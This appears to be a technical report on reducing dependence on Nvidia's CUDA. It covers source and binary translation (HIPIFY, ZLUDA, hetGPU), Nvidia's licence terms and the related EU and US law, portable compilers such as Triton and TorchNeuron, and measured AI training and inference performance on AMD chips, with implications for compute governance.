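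Compilers can also introduce errors. In February 2026, Spectral Compute fixed a fault in SCALE that sometimes left the chip's rounding setting changed after certain operations, so that later calculations could round differently. An error like this might be hard to spot in AI training, because the run wouldn't crash and the developer might see only a slightly worse model. Spectral Compute checks SCALE's results against those of Nvidia's compiler. This comparison should catch many such errors, but only in the programs the company tests.

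Speed depends heavily on how a program uses memory. *Bridging the Vendor Gap* (Osborne, Naumchyk and colleagues, 2026) describes moving Awkward Array to AMD chips. This library handles particle-physics data, where lists vary in length because each collision produces a different number of particles. One of its basic kernels collects numbers from a list of positions that may be scattered across memory. Converted directly to HIP, the kernel ran correctly but 5 to 10 times slower than on Nvidia's chips. When threads in a warp have to take different paths through the code, some wait for the others, and more of them wait in a warp of 64. The scattered requests also overwhelmed the chip's cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data.

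The developers recovered the lost speed by restructuring the kernels. They moved decisions out of the inner loops so that all 64 threads followed the same path, fetched four numbers at a time instead of one, and reduced the number of values each thread had to keep. They also ran two steps as separate kernels, contrary to common practice in CUDA. Merging steps usually helps on Nvidia's chips because the intermediate results can stay in fast memory, but on AMD's the merged kernel needed so much of that memory that fewer threads could run at once, making it slower than two separate kernels.

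Osborne and colleagues state that the restructured kernels match their CUDA equivalents, but their published timings don't test this, since they compare two AMD MI210 GPUs with 128 ordinary processor cores. The GPUs are between 1.03 and 12.5 times as fast, depending on the operation. The case is also close to the worst for AMD. AI programs would probably lose less in a direct conversion, because matrix multiplication reads memory in a regular order.

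A program with more regular calculations did better. *Mixed-Precision Performance Portability* (2025) describes how Venkat, Świrydowicz and colleagues converted FFTMatvec, a CUDA program that multiplies vectors by very large matrices in which the same blocks repeat along the diagonals. Researchers have used the program for tsunami early warning. hipify-perl converted almost all of the code, but AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's cuTENSOR library lacked one function, so the team wrote its own kernel to replace it.

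The program then ran on AMD chips, but one of its two kinds of multiplication was slow, which the team traced to the rocBLAS library. For matrices with 100 rows and 5,000 columns, rocBLAS started 5,000 groups of threads per matrix and gave each group only 100 products to add up, so the chip spent too much time starting groups. The team wrote a better kernel and added it to the development version of rocBLAS, without changing FFTMatvec. Other programs that multiply matrices of this shape benefit from the same fix.

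FFTMatvec spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory, so the team measured how much of each chip's peak memory speed it used. Its main kernels reached about 70 per cent on AMD's MI250X and MI300X but only about 35 per cent on the newer MI355X, probably because AMD had not yet tuned its rocBLAS library for that chip. If so, early buyers of the MI355X would have had to wait for AMD to tune the library, or do it themselves, to get the chip's full performance. The program also ran on 4,096 GPUs of the Frontier supercomputer, which shows that converted code can work across a large machine. But the tests covered only AMD's chips, and three of the four authors list AMD as an affiliation.

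Atif and colleagues compared HIP, SYCL and other ways of writing one program for many makers' chips, using software from particle-physics experiments, and found no single best choice. Starting a kernel takes from a few microseconds to many tens of microseconds, and generally longer on AMD's chips than on Nvidia's. HIP added no large delay of its own, but Kokkos, a popular C++ library for portable programs, could add many tens of microseconds on AMD's chips. If a kernel runs for 20 microseconds and takes 40 to start, the chip may be idle two-thirds of the time. Some of the problems came more from immature compilers than from the chips. One basic operation ran 35 times slower in OpenMP, another portable system, than in CUDA on the same Nvidia hardware, and newer versions of the compiler closed most of the gap.

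The test programs in these three studies started out as code for ordinary processors, and most of the findings are descriptions rather than timings. None of the studies trained a neural network or published timings of the same program on both Nvidia's and AMD's chips. They explain why converted code can be slow and how engineers can speed it up, but they do not show how much utilisation an AI developer would lose by switching.

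### Who gains from source translation

Source translation requires the source code, so people who have only the compiled program can't use it. (ZLUDA, a translation layer, works on compiled programs instead.) This requirement matters less in AI than in many other fields, because PyTorch and most of the software around it are open source, and companies that train large models have the source for the code they write.

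Someone also has to maintain the converted program. A team that converts its code once and then edits the HIP version has to keep two versions in step. Venkat and colleagues avoided this by keeping only the CUDA source and running HIPIFY every time they compiled, but they still had to deal with anything HIPIFY could not convert. HIP itself also changes. In version 7.0 of ROCm, the software platform that includes HIP, AMD changed some functions to make it easier to write code for several makers' chips, and it warned in its *ROCm 7.0.0 release notes* that developers might have to recompile existing programs.

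Finally, the new chip needs well-tuned libraries, which take the most work. AMD is still adding to its own, and its *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes*, from November 2026, list new HIP functions and matrix routines. Users of standard PyTorch operations benefit from AMD's work, but a small team with many hand-written CUDA kernels has to do its own tuning and may find it cheaper to keep buying from Nvidia.

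Large AI companies gain the most, because they have the source code, the engineers, and chip orders large enough for savings from a lower price to cover the cost of converting the code. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes how Meta trains models on AMD's GPUs despite its long history of writing code for Nvidia's. Meta uses both, along with chips of its own design, to reduce costs and avoid depending on one supplier. The paper has 58 authors, which suggests that the work took many engineers.

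Software lock-in is therefore probably weakest for the companies that matter most to compute governance, those that train the largest models. A company that cannot legally buy Nvidia's or AMD's best chips is in a different position. HIPIFY is open source, so a Chinese chip maker can adapt it in much less time than it takes to design a competitive chip, but it would still have to write and tune its own equivalents of rocBLAS and AMD's other libraries.

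## Running compiled CUDA programs on other chips: ZLUDA

ZLUDA, a free translation layer by Andrzej Janik, lets some compiled CUDA programs run unchanged on AMD's consumer GPUs, so the user doesn't need the source code. It replaces Nvidia's driver and translates the kernels when the program loads them.

### How ZLUDA works

A CUDA program reaches the GPU through Nvidia's driver library (`nvcuda.dll` on Windows, `libcuda.so` on Linux). ZLUDA supplies a file with the same name that offers the same functions. As ZLUDA's *Quick start* explains, Windows users start the program through ZLUDA's launcher, and Linux users put ZLUDA's folder first in the list of folders the system searches for libraries. The system then loads ZLUDA's file, so ZLUDA receives every call meant for Nvidia's driver. Many calls are easy to handle. For example, when the program requests GPU memory, ZLUDA gets it through AMD's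 HIP software.

The binaries in a compiled program can't run on an AMD chip, so ZLUDA has to translate the kernels from the PTX stored alongside those binaries. ZLUDA's compiler breaks the PTX into individual instructions and their operands, adapts whatever AMD's chips handle differently, and writes the result as intermediate code for LLVM, a free compiler toolkit that AMD also uses. AMD's software then compiles this code into instructions for the chip in the machine.

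The central steps of the number-doubling kernel from the previous section would look roughly like this at each stage:

| Step | PTX | LLVM code | AMD instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the number | `ld.global.f32 %f1, [%rd1];` | `%a = load float, ptr addrspace(1) %p` | `global_load_b32 v2, v[0:1], off` |
| Add it to itself | `add.f32 %f2, %f1, %f1;` | `%b = fadd float %a, %a` | `v_add_f32 v2, v2, v2` |
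| Store the result | `st.global.f32 [%rd1], %f2;` | `store float %b, ptr addrspace(1) %p` | `global_store_b32 v[0:1], v2, off` |

Each line here has a direct counterpart. Other PTX instructions, such as those for Nvidia's matrix units, have no counterpart on some AMD chips, so ZLUDA has to build them from simpler instructions. ZLUDA also saves the translated kernels to disk, so a program starts faster the second time.

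ZLUDA cannot run a program without PTX, according to Phoronix's 2024 article *AMD Quietly Funded A Drop-In CUDA Implementation Built On ROCm*. A software maker could block ZLUDA by leaving out PTX and shipping only binaries, but its program would then also fail on later generations of Nvidia's own chips.

### Closed libraries and undocumented functions

AI programs rely on Nvidia's libraries, such as cuBLAS and cuDNN, for much of their computation. ZLUDA redirects these calls to AMD's own libraries, for example from cuBLAS to rocBLAS and from cuDNN to MIOpen. It can't simply translate Nvidia's libraries, because they are closed and most of the kernels in cuBLAS come as binaries. Nvidia's product terms also license cuDNN and the rest of its development software solely for use on Nvidia's platforms.

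The two companies' libraries don't match function for function, so ZLUDA's developers have to bridge the differences one at a time. In 2025 they were trying to run a small test program for GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The test makes 8,186 calls to 44 different CUDA functions. It initially failed on the first call. By July, according to ZLUDA (2025), it reached the 552nd, and the developers had written 16 of the 44 functions.

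Some of the functions that CUDA programs call, which Janik calls the "Dark API", are missing from Nvidia's public documentation. Even a program that only adds 1 and 2 uses them. ZLUDA's developers have to work out what these functions do by logging calls on a real Nvidia system, and Nvidia could change the functions without telling anyone.

One advantage of redirecting library calls is that the heaviest calculations run on code AMD has tuned for its own chips. According to ZLUDA's documentation, llama.cpp reaches native speed if the user compiles it to use cuBLAS. Without cuBLAS, it relies more on its own CUDA kernels, which ZLUDA has to translate, and it may run more slowly.

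The same instructions recommend compiling llama.cpp for Nvidia chip versions 8.0, 8.6 or 8.9. The H100 is version 9.0 and has matrix instructions that those versions lack. Kernels that depend on these matrix instructions, like those in FlashAttention-3, would be much harder to translate.

### Getting the same numbers

A translated program should also give the same results as on an Nvidia chip. On Nvidia's chips, each instruction can specify how to round its result and whether to treat extremely small numbers (below about 10⁻³⁸ in the usual 32-bit format) as zero. AMD's chips control this with settings that apply until the program changes them, so ZLUDA has to insert an instruction to change the settings wherever two neighbouring operations need different ones.

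Changing the settings around every operation would be slow. AMD's HIP does something like this for one type of rounded addition. Each use takes a function call and two changes of setting, which Janik considered far too slow. ZLUDA's compiler instead maps every path through a kernel and looks for the smallest set of places where the settings must change.

The results can still be wrong. Suppose a kernel adds the same two numbers twice, first with tiny results set to zero and then with them kept. LLVM's optimiser ignores the change of setting, so it treats the second addition as a duplicate and reuses the first result. Janik describes such cases as rare, but correcting them would require changes to LLVM itself.

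Early versions of ZLUDA ignored many of these details because they ran mostly 3D graphics programs, where the worst outcome was a pixel of a slightly different shade. The developers later began testing instructions with every possible input, about 4.3 billion for an instruction with a single 32-bit input, and checking the results. By July 2025 they had found and fixed several bugs this way but had not yet tested every instruction. Neural networks usually tolerate small rounding differences, so AI developers need exact agreement less than scientists do. But if a training run goes badly on translated kernels, AI developers may find it hard to tell whether the model or the translation caused the problem.

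### Who paid for ZLUDA

Janik started ZLUDA in 2020 for Intel's GPUs while working at Intel. Intel considered developing it but declined to pay for it, and Janik gave it up in 2021. AMD hired him as a contractor in 2022 to adapt it to AMD's chips. The work was secret, so ZLUDA identified AMD's GPUs to programs only as "Graphics Device" to keep automatically uploaded benchmark results from revealing it.

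AMD stopped paying Janik in early 2024 without releasing a product, and he published the code, which Phoronix reports his contract allowed. He had no other obvious sponsor. Tom's Hardware's *Software allows CUDA code to run on AMD and Intel GPUs* quotes him as saying, "We've run out of GPU companies."

In August 2024 AMD asked Janik to take the code down. It had approved the release by email, but its legal department now considered the email not binding. Tom's Hardware's *AMD asks developer to take down open source ZLUDA* suggests AMD feared legal trouble over Nvidia's licence terms. Janik said he had heard nothing from Nvidia. He started again from the code that predated the AMD contract.

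By October he had found a commercial sponsor, whose name he did not disclose. He announced that he aimed to regain the lost ground within a year and was shifting the focus to machine learning, with PyTorch among the targets. He also dropped support for AMD's data-centre chips, because ZLUDA had never worked as well with their 64-thread warps. Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* guesses that the sponsor was an AI company that wanted to run CUDA programs on AMD's data-centre chips, even though the version it funded didn't support them.

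The project had two full-time developers by mid-2025. In January 2026 its developers reported full support for llama.cpp. ZLUDA's change log for version 6 lists many fixes for PyTorch and some of the functions needed by vLLM, a popular program for serving language models to many users. Janik announced that version in ZLUDA (2026) on 29 June 2026. By then the funding had ended, and ZLUDA was once more a "weekend project". Janik now works on whatever he finds most entertaining, including support for PhysX, an Nvidia physics library used in older games.

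A translation layer needs steady funding because the software on both sides of it keeps changing. Nvidia adds functions and PTX instructions, and in 2025 AMD renumbered the commands in one of its compiler libraries. The number ZLUDA sent for "compile" now referred to a different operation, so programs failed without any explanation. Chip makers may also have a strategic reason not to pay for this upkeep, because developers whose programs run well through ZLUDA have less reason to write versions for AMD's own platform.

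Other developers have continued to build on ZLUDA. In September 2026 one of them released scripts that install it on Windows and connect it to AMD's libraries. According to *NVIDIA护城河被撬开！AMD显卡Windows上成功跑通CUDA* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the developer used this setup to train a network with 2.2 million weights on a Radeon RX 9060 XT, a gaming card. Training ran at about 13,300 steps per second, but was much faster after the developer rewrote the program to use neither ZLUDA nor PyTorch's C++ library. Nvidia's cuDNN, TensorRT (a library for running finished models quickly) and NCCL did not work. cuDNN may have failed simply because AMD's standard Windows kit doesn't include MIOpen. NCCL is more important for large models because it exchanges data between GPUs.

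### hetGPU: one file for four makers' chips

*HETGPU* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes hetGPU, a research prototype that replaces PTX with its own intermediate code, which assumes no particular warp size. When a program starts, hetGPU translates this code for the machine's chip, so a developer can distribute one file for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Tenstorrent. Tenstorrent's processors are the hardest of the four to support because they have many independent cores and no warps.

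hetGPU can't run existing CUDA programs in compiled form. Developers have to recompile their source code with its compiler, and the team had to rewrite some of its ten test kernels because the prototype lacked a common operation for exchanging data within a warp. It therefore solves a different problem from ZLUDA's: it saves developers from making a separate version for each chip, but it doesn't help users whose software supplier supports only Nvidia.

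The overheads Yang and colleagues measured look small. On an H100, hetGPU multiplied two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices at 3.5 trillion operations per second, compared with 3.8 trillion for an ordinary CUDA kernel, a loss of about 8 per cent. On an AMD gaming card the loss was about 6 per cent. Adding up a million numbers took 5 to 15 per cent longer than in native code. The first translation of each kernel took 10 to 200 milliseconds, which hardly matters in a long job.

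But the ordinary kernels in this comparison were slow because they didn't use the chips' matrix units. hetGPU can't use those units either. On the same task, Nvidia's cuBLAS reached 9 trillion operations per second and AMD's equivalent library reached 7 trillion. Compared with these libraries, which an AI developer would normally use, hetGPU was about 61 per cent slower on the H100 and 53 per cent slower on the AMD card.

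hetGPU can also move a job between different makers' chips while it is running. The team started a 30-second matrix calculation on an H100, moved it to an AMD card and then to a Tenstorrent board, and got the same result with 2.2 seconds of interruption in total. An owner of a mixed collection of chips might find this useful, for instance when one of them fails.

Yang and colleagues also cite a study in which ZLUDA correctly translated only about 2.5 per cent of the instruction patterns in a benchmark. The study was done while ZLUDA was being rebuilt, so the figure is weak evidence of how well version 6 works.

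### Nvidia's licence clause

Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the May 2026 licence for CUDA 13.3, forbids users to "reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble" any part of "the output generated using SDK elements" if they do this "for the purpose of translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". The SDK is Nvidia's software development kit, which includes its compiler, so the "output" includes the PTX and binaries in a compiled program. The same wording appears in Nvidia's *End User License Agreement* (2021).

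The clause is narrower than the Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024) suggests. It restricts reverse engineering and does not mention running a program that someone has translated. It also binds only people who have accepted the licence, and someone who buys a program for a computer with an AMD card may never have installed Nvidia's kit. However, developers who include parts of the kit in their programs must distribute those programs on terms consistent with Nvidia's, so the restriction may reach the buyer through the program's own licence.

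It is also debatable whether ZLUDA decompiles anything. Decompiling normally means working back from machine code towards source code. ZLUDA works in the other direction, from PTX to machine code, as Nvidia's driver does. Nvidia could answer that the clause explicitly mentions translation to other platforms and would have little effect if it didn't cover the most obvious way to do that. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

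The clause does not cover converting source code with tools such as HIPIFY, because programmers write that code rather than generating it with Nvidia's tools. Tom's Hardware calls recompiling "perfectly legal". But another term of the licence could cause difficulty, because it allows people to use the kit to develop applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs, and hipify-clang needs CUDA installed.

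### What the law allows

Nvidia's licence states that developers own the applications they build with CUDA. Nvidia would therefore have trouble claiming copyright infringement against a user who translates such an application, except over any parts of Nvidia's own libraries that it contains, and would have to rely mainly on contract claims.

Part of that contract may be void in the European Union. The Software Directive of 2009 lets a lawful user decompile a program without the owner's permission if this is indispensable for making an independently written program work with it. The user may decompile only the necessary parts and may not use the results to copy the program's code. A contract cannot remove this right. A developer in the EU who decompiles CUDA software to learn how ZLUDA should interact with it therefore has a good defence against Nvidia's clause.

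The legal position of people who only run ZLUDA is less certain. The right to decompile covers obtaining information, but ZLUDA translates whole kernels to execute them. The Directive lets lawful users adapt a program where its intended use requires this, but a contract can override that permission.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar product in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012). World Programming had written software that ran programs in the language of SAS, a statistics package, so customers could leave SAS without rewriting their programs. The court held that copyright does not protect a program's functions or its programming language. It also held that a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing and testing a program to learn how it works. World Programming had studied SAS this way, without decompiling its code. On this reasoning, Janik is allowed to write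 functions that behave like CUDA's.

American courts decided the same dispute differently. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that World Programming had broken its licence, which prohibited reverse engineering, and left in place damages of about $79 million. Nvidia's licence specifies Delaware law and the courts of Santa Clara County, California, so a company with assets in the United States should probably give the American ruling more weight than the European one.

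*Google v Oracle* (2021) helps ZLUDA only with copyright. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code that declare the Java platform's functions, so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android phones. The US Supreme Court ruled that this was fair use. ZLUDA's reuse of the names and formats of CUDA's functions looks similar, and a court might well find it fair use for the same reasons. But the ruling did not concern a contract, so someone who has accepted Nvidia's terms could still be liable for breaking them.

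### Could the licence do the work of an export control?

In practice, the clause in Nvidia's licence is a poor substitute for a public rule. If Nvidia could use it to stop everyone from running CUDA programs on other chips, it would support the export rules, because a Chinese company unable to buy Nvidia's best chips would also be unable to move its CUDA software to Huawei's.

An export control applies to people whether or not they have agreed to it, and the government can prosecute those who break it. Nvidia would have to enforce its clause itself, and to do that it would have to discover that a company had translated CUDA programs, probably inside a private data centre in China. It could sue in California, but the United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments, and a Chinese court might be reluctant to protect an American company's hold over domestic chip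 makers. Tom's Hardware thought the clause might be aimed mainly at those chip makers, one of which, Denglin Technology, advertises processors compatible with CUDA's programming model.

Nvidia can also end the licence of a user who breaches it and doesn't fix the breach within 30 days. This could worry Chinese companies that still run many Nvidia chips, but it matters little to a company that has stopped using them. Nvidia can also end the licence of anyone who sues it over the kit, which discourages companies that depend on CUDA from challenging the clause.

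Nvidia's interests also differ from the government's. Nvidia gains most from enforcing the clause where it could sell the customer its own chip instead. Where export rules forbid the sale, Nvidia loses no immediate revenue when a customer moves to Huawei, though it may lose future sales if the rules change. Nvidia could also waive the clause for a business partner, or a competition authority could force Nvidia to drop it. The licence does require users to obey American export law, but this only makes an existing legal duty a contractual one as well.

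Even if everyone obeyed the clause, little would change for large AI developers, because they have the source code they need and the clause does not stop them from converting it.

### Desktop programs and large AI workloads

Binary translation has made desktop users somewhat less dependent on Nvidia. ZLUDA is most useful for closed-source programs that have no AMD version. Phoronix ran commercial 3D rendering software with it in 2024. In an old game, *Mafia II*, ZLUDA version 6 roughly tripled the frame rate with PhysX effects turned on. The benefit is smaller for llama.cpp, because its source code is public and anyone can compile it directly for AMD's chips.

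Translating compiled programs has removed almost no lock-in for large AI workloads. ZLUDA doesn't support the AMD chips that fill data centres, and neither ZLUDA nor hetGPU produces code for Huawei's Ascend. The network in the September 2026 test had 2.2 million weights and ran on one card. A language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, is more than 3,000 times as large, and training it quickly takes many chips that exchange data constantly. Neither project has published a training run of that kind.

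Some of these limits may not last. Janik expects AMD's planned merger of its gaming and data-centre designs to make server chips easier to support. A Chinese chip maker could also assign far more engineers to a translation layer than the two who worked on ZLUDA at its peak. Even so, a translation layer would be of little use to the companies that train the largest models. It could help them start work on a new chip sooner, but they would have to rewrite their most important kernels to get good speed from that chip.

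## Portable compilers and frameworks

Most people who build AI models write in PyTorch or in JAX, Google's equivalent, and have no CUDA code of their own to translate. A compiler produces the code for the chip they use. If the chip's maker has supplied a good compiler, moving a model to that chip can take a one-line change.

PyTorch normally runs one operation at a time, using a ready-made kernel for each. Suppose a model adds a number to every entry of a matrix, scales the results and sets the negative ones to zero. PyTorch runs three kernels, and each writes its results to memory for the next to fetch. If the developer calls `torch.compile`, PyTorch first records the operations as a graph. A compiler called Inductor then merges neighbouring operations into new kernels, which avoids most of these memory reads and writes. According to Zhang and colleagues, merging cuts memory traffic by a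 factor of two to five. Inductor writes its GPU kernels in the Triton language, so many developers run Triton code without writing any.

### A matrix multiplication in Triton

Triton is a free, Python-based language that OpenAI released in 2021. The kernel below multiplies two N×N matrices, where N is a multiple of the tile sizes.

```python
@triton.jit
def matmul(A, B, C, N, BM: tl.constexpr, BN: tl.constexpr, BK: tl.constexpr):
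    row = tl.program_id(0) * BM + tl.arange(0, BM)
    col = tl.program_id(1) * BN + tl.arange(0, BN)
    k = tl.arange(0, BK)
    total = tl.zeros((BM, BN), dtype=tl.float32)
    for start in range(0, N, BK):
        a = tl.load(A + row[:, None] * N + (start + k)[None, :])
        b = tl.load(B + (start + k)[:, None] * N + col[None, :])
        total += tl.dot(a, b)
    tl.store(C + row[:, None] * N + col[None, :], total)
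```

The chip runs many copies of this program, and each computes one tile of the result, BM rows high and BN columns wide. `program_id` gives the copy its position in the grid of tiles. On each pass through the loop, the copy loads one tile from A and one from B, multiplies them and adds the product to a running total. With N = 4,096, result tiles of 128 by 128 and BK = 64, there are 1,024 copies, and each runs the loop 64 times.

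The code doesn't specify threads, warps or fast memory. Triton's backend for each kind of chip fills in these details. It divides each tile among the threads, places tiles in fast memory, turns `tl.dot` into the chip's own matrix instructions and arranges for the chip to fetch the next tiles while it multiplies the current ones. The Nvidia backend produces PTX, and the AMD backend produces AMD instructions from the same source. To sum a row, a programmer writes `tl.sum`, and the compiler generates the right number of steps for the chip's warp size. This avoids the wrong totals that a careless HIP conversion can produce.

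TileLang, a newer open-source language that began at Peking University, also works on tiles but lets the programmer choose which ones go into fast memory. The compiler assigns the threads. DeepSeek released its V4-Pro model on 24 April 2026. Within five days, engineers had ported TileLang code for the model's attention step (which relates each word to the others) to AMD's chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. DeepSeek also uses TileLang for Huawei's chips.

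### What stays specific to the chip

A Triton kernel that runs on two chips may still need different settings on each, most clearly for tile size. AMD's MI350X has 256 compute units and Nvidia's B200 has 148. This example assumes each unit works on one tile at a time. With tiles of 256 by 256, the multiplication above has 256 tiles, so the MI350X finishes in one round. The B200 needs two rounds, and 40 of its units sit idle in the second. Tiles of 128 by 128 take a quarter as long each, so the B200 needs seven shorter rounds and finishes about an eighth sooner than with the large tiles. The MI350X gains no speed from the smaller tiles and has to fetch twice as much data.

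Another setting controls how many tiles the chip fetches ahead. The B200 has a dedicated unit for copying data, so fetching four to seven stages ahead can help. The MI350X lacks one, and Zhang and colleagues found that about two stages worked best. They adjusted settings like these in a Triton attention kernel from Meta's recommendation models and replaced one slow mathematical function. These changes cut the kernel's time on the MI350X from 1.47 to 0.59 milliseconds, making it faster there than on the B200.

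Triton can test several settings and keep the fastest, but Meta's recommendation models contain thousands of different matrix shapes, too many to test each one. The team therefore uses Origami, a program that calculates the best tile size for AMD's matrix library. For each candidate, Origami counts the rounds as above, then estimates how long the arithmetic and the memory traffic would take. It uses only the longer of the two times, because the chip does both at once. The search takes microseconds, and the chosen kernels run on average at 93 per cent of the speed of the best kernels found by exhaustive testing. To adapt Origami to another chip, engineers mainly have to replace a few hardware constants.

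Portable code sacrifices some speed. AMD wrote the attention kernels for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model than V4-Pro, in Triton and again in FlyDSL, a language that gives programmers close control over instructions on AMD's chips. The FlyDSL versions were 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast. But attention is only one part of training, and moving away from Triton attention kernels made the whole run 9 per cent faster. Merging small operations, mostly with kernels written in Triton, had already doubled the run's speed. Most of the gain therefore came from portable code, and the rest came from code that ties its users to AMD, much as FlashAttention-3 ties them to Nvidia.

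### Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium

Google's TPUs don't group threads into warps as Nvidia's GPUs do. Developers usually program them through JAX and XLA, Google's compiler. JAX records a whole function as a graph of operations. XLA then merges operations, arranges the data in memory and produces code for a TPU, GPU or CPU. Because XLA has the whole graph, it can also plan how chips exchange data. Google trains its largest models with JAX and XLA.

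XLA works best when the size of every matrix is fixed before compilation. If a program receives a sentence of a new length, XLA may have to compile the program again, so developers often pad inputs to a few standard lengths. They write their own kernels in Pallas, a tile language like Triton, for operations that XLA handles badly. PyTorch users can run their programs on TPUs through an adapter, PyTorch/XLA, but it has never been as convenient as PyTorch on a GPU.

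Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has largely given up PyTorch/XLA, which it used for its own AI chip, Trainium. It ended support for training in release 2.30 of its Neuron software (AWS, *Neuron no longer supports PyTorch/XLA for training starting with Neuron 2.30*), and support for running finished models is due to end in release 2.34. The replacement, TorchNeuron, entered public beta in October 2026. Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, shows a training loop where the developer's only change is adding `.to('neuron')` to one line. TorchNeuron registers Trainium through an extension point that PyTorch offers to any chip maker, so a competitor could do the same without Nvidia's or Amazon's permission.

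The one-line change works only if TorchNeuron supports every operation and number format the model uses. When PyTorch runs operations one at a time, any operation without a Trainium version runs on the machine's ordinary processor, according to AWS's *What is TorchNeuron?* The developer gets a warning and a correct result, but the model may run very slowly. With `torch.compile`, which AWS recommends for production, compilation stops by default if TorchNeuron can record an operation but not convert it. TorchNeuron runs 64-bit floating-point operations with only 32 bits, and the fast 8-bit formats need the newest chip, Trainium3.

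Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA's Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026) gives a rough measure of these gaps. In August, AWS ran PyTorch's test suite on TorchNeuron and recorded about 154,000 outcomes. About 39,000 of these were tests that AWS deliberately skipped, some 22,000 of them because Trainium had no version of the operation. The suite covers many functions that few models use, so skipping a quarter of it doesn't mean that a quarter of models would fail. But the TorchNeuron beta excludes or restricts sparse matrices and inputs of varying size, which some real programs need.

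TorchNeuron does not convert CUDA kernels, so developers have to rewrite them in NKI, Amazon's kernel language. Cartesia, a voice AI company, moved its PyTorch code with few changes but was still writing NKI kernels for the layers that mattered most for speed. After several months of work with AWS, Deepgram, a speech recognition company, reported processing about 60 per cent more audio per dollar on Trainium than on its GPUs. That figure comes from Amazon's own announcement.

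### Meta's training on AMD chips

The best public evidence on moving large AI workloads off Nvidia chips comes from Meta. Zhang and colleagues describe how the company trains recommendation models, which choose posts and advertisements, on tens of thousands of AMD MI350X chips. They compared ten production models on equal numbers of MI350Xs and Nvidia B200s. On average, the AMD chips processed 1.2 per cent more examples per second. Individual models ranged from 18 per cent slower to 30 per cent faster on AMD, and six of the ten were slower. A company with both kinds of chip can assign each model to the one that suits it.

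This took much more than recompiling. For one model that ranks posts, the direct port reached only two-thirds of the speed the team eventually got from the same chips. Part of the improvement came from changing how the model trains. Because the MI350X has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and the B200 has 180, the team could process more examples at once and store intermediate results that a chip with less memory would have to recalculate. These changes made training 26 per cent faster, and better kernels provided the rest of the improvement.

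Some kernels needed a new algorithm. One of them checks millions of table positions and counts the invalid ones. In the CUDA version, every thread that finds an error adds to a single shared counter. The MI350X consists of eight smaller chips, which have to coordinate each time a thread updates the counter. When a fifth of the positions were invalid, the kernel took 8.5 times as long on the MI350X as when none were, compared with 3.3 times on the B200. The team had each group of 1,024 threads add up its own errors first and update the counter once. That made the kernel more than four times as fast in this case, and faster than on the B200. AI agents did some of the tuning for other kernels.

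The near-equal average was measured under different power limits. Meta caps the B200 at 750 watts, below the 1,000 watts of Nvidia's standard version, and lets the MI350X draw 1,000 watts, with short bursts above that. The B200 does more work per watt. But the test used the same number of examples per step on both chips, which left some of the MI350X's extra memory unused. With more examples per step, one model's speed on the MI350X rose from 94 to 110 per cent of its speed on the B200. Twelve AMD employees co-wrote the paper.

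Recommendation models also differ from the language models that compute governance mostly concerns. Meta (2026) explains that language models need enormous amounts of arithmetic, whereas communication between chips holds recommendation models back. Matrix multiplication, which takes up more of a language model's time, took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long on the MI350X as on the B200. That gap might be smaller for language models, because they use more regular matrix shapes and rarely use the 32-bit format that the MI350X has to emulate. The runs also used only 8 to 128 chips each. Zhang and colleagues mention language-model training on more than 2,000 MI350X chips but don't publish its speed.

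Other developers have trained language models on AMD hardware. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, 2025) concludes that AMD's chips, network and software are ready for "competitive large-scale pretraining". AMD and Meta's PyTorch team ran DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 of AMD's older MI325X chips. According to PyTorch, the speed per chip at 1,024 chips was 96 per cent of the speed at 128. This is good evidence that AMD's software can coordinate a thousand chips, but it does not compare AMD with Nvidia.

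### InferenceX and AgentX: rapid gains from a low start

The speed of running finished models for users has improved even faster. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, runs InferenceX, an automated benchmark that repeatedly tests how fast chips serve language models as their software changes. On 1 March 2026, it tested Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on eight of AMD's MI355X chips (a faster, liquid-cooled version of the MI350X). With four simultaneous requests, each user received 6.6 tokens per second. By 26 March, each user received 78.9 tokens per second on the same chips, and the highest total output per chip had risen 7.7-fold.

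SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* traces most of this to one fix. Kimi's attention step has 64 parallel parts, called heads, which were split evenly across eight chips. AMD's fast attention kernel accepted 16 or 128 heads per chip, but not 8, so the serving software fell back on a general Triton kernel. The fix duplicated each chip's 8 heads to make 16 so that the fast kernel could be used. The model ran far faster, even though half of the attention work was now redundant. The portable code had kept the model working, but it had also hidden that the fast kernel was not in use.

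DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved even more, with these highest outputs per MI355X:

| Date in 2026 | State of the software | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April | 8-bit numbers, attention in ordinary PyTorch | 67 |
| 2 May | 4-bit numbers, attention in TileLang | 500 |
| 10 May | More merged and hand-tuned kernels | 1,503 |
| 21 May | New Triton and FlyDSL kernels | 2,256 |

SemiAnalysis gets its advertised 110-fold gain by comparing a test with only 8 simultaneous requests, which gave 20 tokens per second, with a later test that had 256. The gain is 33-fold when measured from the first day's best result. Measured from 2 May, when the model first ran at a usable speed, it is 12- to 14-fold at the response speeds most users would want.

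A chip can't exceed its peak performance, so one whose output rose 110-fold must have started at less than 2 per cent of that peak, even allowing for the change to 4-bit numbers, which doubles the peak. Most of the improvement came from removing faults and filling in missing kernels, which can't be repeated on the same model. AMD's training run for DeepSeek-V4-Flash had less room for improvement. AMD's software raised the speed of 32 MI355X chips from 440 to 1,379 trillion operations per second each, or from about 18 to 55 per cent of peak. Even perfect software could now multiply that speed by only 1.8.

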